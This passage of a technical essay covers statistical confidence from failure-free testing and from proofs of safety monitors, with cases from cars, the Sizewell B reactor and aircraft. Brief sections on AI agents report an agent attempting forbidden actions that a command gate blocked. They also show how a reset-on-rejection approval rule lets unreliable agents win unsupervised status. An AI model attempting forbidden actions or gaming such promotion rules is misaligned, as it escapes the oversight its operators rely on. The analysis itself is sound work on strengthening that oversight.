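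For a clean record, the worst case is easy to describe. If the car meets the target, its rate is exactly ε, and if it doesn't, its rate is only just above the limit p that the assessor wants to support. A clean record then distinguishes the two as poorly as possible. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

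Setting C to 95% and solving for n gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}.$$

In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it.

| Prior confidence that the target is met | Fatality-free miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The first and third rows are their published results, and the other two follow from the same formula. At even odds, the answer is almost the same as RAND's, but RAND's 95% confidence concerns how often an unsafe car would pass the test, while the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this car.

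The last row shows how much the prior contributes. An assessor who is already 95% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human has accepted the weaker claim before the test begins. If the assessor starts at 90%, the 69 million miles only raise that confidence to 95%. In this method, no number of miles without a failure can support a rate below ε, because the assessor started with no grounds for believing the rate was that low.

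So the 90% needs strong evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues would base it mainly on safety subsystems simple enough to verify by conventional means, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning. Even a proof that the subsystem has no faults doesn't justify complete confidence, so they suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of safety faults, and lowering it if the historical data are doubtful. Simulated driving without failures can add some confidence. Good prior evidence cuts the required mileage by a factor of four but still leaves 69 million miles to drive, which fits Littlewood and Strigini's earlier conclusion.

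### When the data leave out what failed

Many operating records don't distinguish a monitor's missed dangers from its needless interventions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the conservative method to assess how much this matters, using the example of a monitor that decides at each step whether to allow or override a car's planned movement.

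Until a monitor fails, an assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the record shows the type of each failure, because there are no failures to classify. After the first failure, the number depends heavily on the kind of record. In one case, the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. To return to 95% confidence, the assessor needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions if the record doesn't show the type of error, but may need ten trillion if it does.

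The more detailed record sets a stricter test because it can contradict a more specific belief. Suppose the assessor has evidence about the monitor's total error rate but none about each type of error. The assessor could then believe that a good monitor might intervene needlessly but would never miss a danger. One missed danger would show that the monitor is not good in this sense. Under the worst belief compatible with the evidence, confidence therefore drops to zero, and no amount of later success can restore it. If the record shows only that one error occurred, the error could have been a needless intervention, so the monitor could still be good.

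The zero comes from the extreme assumption that one type of error may be impossible. The figure of ten trillion applies when the assessor has grounds for giving each type a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. A tester who can classify failures should do so before relying on a claim that confidence has recovered.

### One cause behind many clean tests

Suppose the braking monitor fails whenever the road is wet and never otherwise, and one day in ten is wet. An engineer who runs 100 tests on a single day has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The formula with n = 100 would then put the failure rate below 3%, when it is 10%. One test on each of 100 unrelated days would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The engineer's 100 tests sampled the weather only once, so they count as one trial, and one trial without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%.

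Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied the effect of assuming independent tests when assessing the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant. They found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because if the tests are not independent, software that fails far too often may still be very likely to pass a long test. Their method lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

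*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that more clean results can eventually reduce confidence when there is doubt about whether test results are independent. Suppose, for example, that an engineer is 90% sure that a system fails independently on one trial in 10,000. The alternative is a system that always fails in half of all conditions and never in the other half, and conditions stay the same throughout the test. The first clean trial raises the engineer's confidence in the good system to about 95%. After 10,000 clean trials it is down to 87%, and after 100,000 it is below 0.1%, because the good system should have failed about ten times by then, while the bad one could pass forever in favourable conditions. A real engineer might also start to suspect that the system is better than expected, or that the test equipment isn't recording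 failures.

### Conditions, definitions and updates

Tests may also leave out the conditions that cause failure. The braking monitor with the 22.5 m threshold passes every test at up to 15 m/s, as calculated earlier. A million tests without a failure would put its failure rate below 0.0003%, but only at those speeds. If one approach in 100 is at 20 m/s, the car crashes on 1% of all approaches.

A record can show zero failures because of how failure was defined. In *FixDrive*, "no collision" means that the car stays more than 10 cm from every other object, so a car that passes 20 cm from a cyclist obeys the rule. The average margins in the two collision scenarios, about 1.4 m and 4.4 m beyond the limit, are more informative about safety than the pass marks.

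A record of zero failures is weaker evidence when it comes from the monitor's own log, because the log omits any dangers the monitor missed. Salako and Muhammad therefore require someone to establish the correct verdict independently of the monitor's output. If the monitor didn't intervene, later recordings usually show whether it should have. If it braked, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe stop doesn't prove that the stop was necessary.

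The number of trials is also easy to overstate when the monitor is rarely needed. Taneja and Weber tested a gate that checks an AI agent's commands while the agent installs add-ons called skills. In an early run with 54 skills, the gate let no forbidden action through, but the agent attempted one with only four of the skills. Four trials without a miss leave a miss rate of up to 53% open, whereas 54 would limit it to 5.4%. In a later run, the agent attempted a forbidden action with 23 of 53 skills and the gate stopped all 23, which lowers the limit to 12%. Taneja and Weber think the early run had fewer attempts because the agent mostly spent its four turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation, though they had also changed other things between the runs.

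Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles from the earlier example, and its makers then release a new version of its software. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more clean miles the new version needs, depending on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is certain, it needs none. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the first version needed because the first version started with 90% confidence in the strict target, while the new one has only an 80% chance of being as good as the first. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city.

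Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that a redesign after a fatal failure could make the earlier data obsolete. The new system would then have hardly any record.

### Ten clean approvals

Some systems for AI agents let a human stop checking an agent's actions once it has a clean record. In Taneja and Weber's design, a person reviews each action of a given kind, such as editing documentation in one project. After enough consecutive approvals, the agent may perform that kind of action without review. A rejection resets the count to zero.

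Taneja and Weber criticise the common choice of ten approvals, which is also still the default in their own software. They propose that the operator first choose a tolerable failure rate ε and then calculate the length of the run from the zero-failure bound:

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \right\rceil.$$

| Tolerable failure rate | Consecutive approvals needed | Expected reviews if the agent fails at exactly this rate |
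| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

Taneja and Weber present the last column as the number of reviews needed for promotion, but it also shows a flaw in the rule. An agent that fails 5% of the time has only a 4.8% chance of passing any particular 59 reviews in a row. But a rejection only restarts the count, so the agent can keep trying, and it is promoted after 392 reviews on average. If the rule requires only ten approvals in a row, an agent that fails 20% of the time is promoted after about 42 reviews on average. The 95% confidence holds for a fixed set of trials chosen in advance, not for the first unbroken run of approvals in a longer history. An assessor should count every reviewed action, including the rejected ones. Taneja and Weber mention a statistical rule that would do this, but for now they prefer the reset because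 it is simpler.

Taneja and Weber are right to be more worried about the reviewer's influence. A human let through every action in the count, and promotion then removes that human. If the reviewer misses a harmful action, it is counted as harmless. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work out from these records alone how often the system would fail without review.

As with a shield's risk per step, a small failure rate per action adds up. At 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions is 99.3%. More generally, the chance of a failure somewhere in the next m actions that n clean trials cannot exclude is

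$$1 - (1-p)^m = 1 - 0.05^{m/n}.$$

After a run of trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's failure rate still allows a 95% chance of at least one failure in the same number of future actions. To bring that chance down to 1%, the clean record has to be about 298 times as long as the period it is meant to cover, so 1,000 unsupervised actions would need about 298,000 clean trials. Chance passes also become more likely when operators promote agents for many kinds of action. If 100 agents each fail at exactly the tolerable rate and each takes one fixed test with a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass.

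In Taneja and Weber's design, 13 of the 33 kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords, never become automatic, however long their record without failures. This seems the right policy for actions whose first failure could be catastrophic, because no realistic number of approvals can show that such a failure is sufficiently unlikely.

### Testing the assumptions of a proof

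A clean record is more useful to an engineer who already has a proof, such as the one for the braking car. The engineer can test the proof's assumptions directly, without waiting for situations that might end in a crash.

This can produce evidence much faster. If the car needs emergency braking once in 1,000 hours, collecting 3,000 emergencies would take three million hours. On a test track, the engineer could measure full braking ten times an hour and have 3,000 measurements after 300 hours. If the brakes reach 5 m/s² every time, the rule of three limits the chance of weaker braking to one in 1,000, provided that the tests are independent and the conditions match those on the road. Each test also measures the deceleration, and a lowest value of 6.5 m/s² would support the assumption better than one of 5.01 m/s².

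The same goes for timing. The drone in Desai and colleagues' stress test crashed 34 times because its backup controller started too late. A log of the backup's starting times could also have revealed harmless delays, exposing the false assumption sooner.

The zero-failure bound also applies to direct tests of this kind. They could support a rate of one in 1,000 for weak brakes, but supporting one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. The tests also have to include conditions in which the assumption could realistically fail. If a car drives for 1,000 hours on dry roads and its monitor never intervenes, the engineer learns nothing about braking in the wet or about whether the backup controller takes over in time.

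## Combining a proof with a measured failure rate

Failure-free testing can show that a complex controller fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, where a *demand* is an occasion on which it must act to prevent an accident. For a simple monitor, a proof may support the stronger claim that it never fails. To find out how often the controller and monitor fail together, an engineer has to combine the test results with the proof.

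### Why the failure rates don't multiply

Suppose the car's main software fails to brake on one approach in 1,000, and so does the monitor. If these failures were independent, both would fail on one approach in a million. But suppose all the failures happen in fog. One approach in 100 is foggy, and in fog each system fails independently with probability 0.1. Both then fail with probability 0.01 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.0001, or on one approach in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if all failures were independent.

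Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that the two systems fail on demand x, and suppose that on any one demand they fail independently. Averaged over all demands, the probability of a joint failure is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where p_A and p_B are here the two failure rates. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both systems. In the fog example it is 0.000099, or almost the whole total.

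Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that developing the two programs by different methods makes joint failures rarer. In theory the covariance can even be negative, if each system does well where the other does badly. But Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, know of no way to claim this with high confidence for a particular system. Estimating the covariance directly seems as hard as testing the whole system as a single unit.

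### Sizewell B

British assessors faced this problem in the early 1990s at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. It has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less.

The primary and secondary systems together were supposed to fail on at most one demand in ten million (Littlewood, 2000, *The use of proof in diversity arguments*). The assessors could justify one in 1,000 for the primary system. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the original target for this system was one in 10,000, but that the regulator accepted the weaker figure after a study found the risk still tolerable. The assessors credited the secondary system with one in 10,000 and multiplied the two figures.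 They didn't assume that the failures were independent. They thought one in 10,000 was very pessimistic for such a simple system, and relied on this pessimism to make up for the dependence.

Littlewood objects that this works only if somebody knows how large the dependence is. He proposes instead using the probability that the secondary system contains any design fault. He remarks that he might believe a claim that a system never fails, but would never believe that it fails once in a billion hours. An engineer can argue for the first claim from simplicity and proof, but to make the second, the engineer has to accept that there are faults and then do an impractical amount of testing to show that they rarely cause failures.

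### The product bound

Littlewood's first version still assumed that a fault in the secondary system was independent of the primary system's failures. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) instead derived this independence in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*.

Call the complex system A and the simple one B. B is *perfect* if it will never fail on any demand, however long it operates. From here on, p_A is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B is the probability that B is not perfect. An imperfect B might still fail very rarely, so p_B isn't a failure rate. The derivation has four steps:

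1. The combined system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so B must be imperfect. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of a system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. This equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) · P(B is imperfect).
3. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The first factor is therefore p_A.
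4. The second factor is p_B, so

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the bound is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

The third step would be wrong for failure rates, because if B fails on an approach, the approach is probably foggy, and A is more likely to fail in fog. Imperfection is a permanent property of B, so learning that B is imperfect doesn't make fog more likely. Failures of A and B can still be dependent, but the first step already assumes the worst about that dependence. The monitor that fails in fog is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is 0.001, ten times the true value.

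A given monitor either has a fault or doesn't, so p_B, the probability that B is imperfect, needs some interpretation. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same kind of development process could have produced for this task. If one in 100 of them is imperfect, p_B is 0.01.

The bound therefore averages over two very different cases. With probability 99%, the monitor is perfect and the system never fails. With probability 1%, the monitor may be useless and the system may fail as often as A alone. This makes a large difference over many demands. If the demands are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n of them is at most

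$$p_B\,\bigl(1 - (1-p_A)^n\bigr).$$

For 100,000 demands, this is 1%. A system that failed independently on each demand with probability 0.00001 would have a 63% chance of failing at least once.

### When beliefs about the two numbers are linked

Littlewood and Rushby distinguish uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world. Uncertainty in the world remains even when we know a coin is fair, because we still can't predict the next toss. Not knowing whether the coin is fair is uncertainty about the world, and more tosses reduce it. The product bound deals only with uncertainty in the world, because it takes p_A and p_B as known.

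In practice, an assessor has only beliefs about p_A and p_B and must average their product over those beliefs. For example, the assessor might see a 1% chance that the developers of both systems misunderstood the same requirement, in which case p_A would be 0.05 and p_B would be 0.5. Otherwise, they would be 0.0005 and 0.005. The averages are still about 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is about 0.00025, or 25 times the bound above. The excess is again a covariance, here between p_A and p_B under the assessor's beliefs.

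Littlewood and Rushby argue that shared causes of this kind are the only sound reason for linked beliefs. Hard demands are not a reason, in their view, since a proof covers hard and easy demands alike. They collect all the shared doubts in a single number C, the probability of a fault that makes both systems certain to fail:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B.$$

P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values for p_A and p_B when there is no such fault. The suggested value for C is 0.00001, the lowest probability that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults. With the earlier values, the total is 0.00002. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, uses a monitor ten times better, with P_B = 0.001, which reduces the total only to 0.000011. This C rules out meeting the Sizewell B requirement of one in ten million, because C alone is 100 times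 larger.

Even this C may be too small, because it comes from a convention about how low a claim may go rather than from any particular assessor's doubts. The assessor with a 1% doubt about the requirements has an average of 0.00025, more than ten times the total of 0.00002.

Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid C by using only what the assessor believes about each number separately. If the assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that p_B is below 0.01, they can be at least 90% confident that the product is below one in ten million. The product can be higher only if at least one claim is false, and the probability of that is at most 5% + 5% = 10%.

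This doesn't limit how bad the remaining 10% could be. At worst, there is a 5% chance that p_A and p_B are both 1, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be about 5%. If the assessor can also rule out values of p_A above 0.001 and of p_B above 0.1, that probability falls to 0.00001.

They also show that multiplication is safe if the assessor first adds one standard deviation to the average of each number. In the example with the misunderstood requirement, this gives about 0.00035, which is above the true average of 0.00025. The assessors at Sizewell B had no such rule for choosing their margin, although this rule is for multiplying a failure rate by a probability of imperfection, not by a second failure rate.

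### What "perfect" refers to

A perfect monitor never allows the critical failure, which for the car is a collision. Even if someone has proved its code correct, the braking monitor is imperfect if the car will ever approach an obstacle at top speed in the wet, where the 40 m threshold is too short. Then p_B is 1, and the bound is no better than p_A. So p_B has to include the chance that any assumption behind the monitor's proof will at some time be false in a way that allows a crash. (Random hardware breakdowns are left out of the calculation for simplicity, though Littlewood and Rushby say they are easy to add.)

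The bound also requires that each system can bring about a safe state on its own. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter that restates the result for engineers, lists a guaranteed safe state among the conditions. A reactor has a safe state because it can shut down, but an aircraft can't just stop in flight.

### Monitors on aircraft

For aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby consider a main system that works continuously and a monitor that can only raise an alarm. Some other system then has to take over the lost function. There are no separate demands, so a failure rate per hour, F_A, replaces p_A:

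$$\text{missed failures per hour} \le M_1 + F_A\,P_{B1},$$

$$\text{needless alarms per hour} \le M_2 + F_{B2}\,P_{B2}.$$

P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is capable of missing a failure, and P_B2 is the probability that it is capable of a needless alarm. F_B2 is the rate of needless alarms if the monitor is capable of them. M₁ and M₂ cover faults in parts that both systems share, such as sensors.

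Critical aircraft functions may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. A main system that fails once in 100,000 hours could meet this requirement with P_B1 just below 0.0001, but only if M₁ is far below one in a billion. Littlewood and Rushby think that suitable design can make M₁ small. That is difficult with shared sensors, and they cite the Qantas accident near Learmonth as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure.

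### Harm from needless interventions

Adding a monitor creates a new way to fail, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose the car needs emergency braking once in 1,000 hours. With p_A = 0.001, the car would crash once in a million hours with the main software alone. With the monitor, the product bound is one crash in 100 million hours. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the monitor is prone to braking needlessly, at a rate of once in 1,000 hours. This averages to one needless braking in 100,000 hours. If more than about one in ten of these caused an equally serious crash, the car would be safer without the monitor.

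Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply each failure rate by the loss from that kind of failure and add the results. For missed failures, they consider P_B1 = 0.001 useful and achievable. For needless alarms with serious consequences, P_B2 may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise such an alarm.

In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second while its pilots tried to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was programmed to treat such readings as implausible and as a sign that a data connection had failed, so it triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main flight displays. The readings were real, but the monitor had followed its rule exactly, so a proof of its code would not have revealed the problem.

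Designing a monitor to avoid false alarms can also make it miss real problems. On the Airbus A340 whose engines ran out of fuel in 2005, a separate computer checked for low fuel, but the warning system used its output only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms. The two researchers would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. A false alarm would only have required the pilots to do some troubleshooting.

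### Where a value for p_B could come from

No test measures p_B directly. Littlewood and Rushby would base it on a formal specification that experts trust, a proof that the implementation meets it, and tests without failures. A single failure would refute the claim of perfection. They regard values between 0.01 and 0.0001 as credible, but use 0.01 in their example because they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

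The record of aircraft software fits two estimates of the probability of imperfection that differ by a factor of 100,000. When Rushby prepared his slides, he counted no crashes caused by software. One explanation is that the strictest development standard brings the probability of imperfection below one in a billion. But there had been several incidents, so the true failure rate might be nearer one in ten million per hour. In that case, the standard might reduce the probability of imperfection only to one in 10,000, with extensive testing responsible for the rest of the reliability. Rushby says he doesn't know which explanation is true.

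Later work tries to derive the value from data. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues model how confidence in perfection changes as a system runs without failure. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

Clean operation lowers p_B more if an imperfect monitor would fail often. Suppose p_B starts at 10%. If an imperfect monitor would fail on one demand in 1,000, then 5,000 clean tests bring p_B below 0.1%. If it would fail on only one in a million, the same tests leave p_B at almost 10%. A monitor that fails so rarely would be nearly as useful as a perfect one, but it counts as no protection in the product bound. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) has since studied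 a second system that only needs to be "quasi-perfect".

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, criticises the pessimistic assumption because it implies that B either never fails or fails at least as often as A, which he finds hard to defend as a realistic belief. The assumption can also become optimistic when an assessor uses it to learn from tests. Suppose A fails on one test and B prevents a system failure. Under the assumption, an imperfect B would have failed too, so B must be perfect and the system can never fail. That conclusion would have been wrong for Desai and colleagues' drone, whose backups averted many potential failures but not all of them. An assessor can avoid this error by updating p_B with a more realistic model and making the pessimistic assumption only in the final calculation.

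The product bound also applies to programs that respond too late, as the drone's backup did. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood propose a full-featured system A, whose running times engineers measure, and a system B that runs only the critical functions. For B, they calculate an upper limit on each running time from models of the code and the processor. If A misses one deadline in 1,000 hours and p_B is 0.01, both miss the same deadline at most once in 100,000 hours on average. Burns and Littlewood argue that for common designs like this, even an assessor's beliefs about the two numbers can be independent. They assume that the deadlines are short enough for safe operation, since both systems could meet a deadline that is too long and still respond too late.
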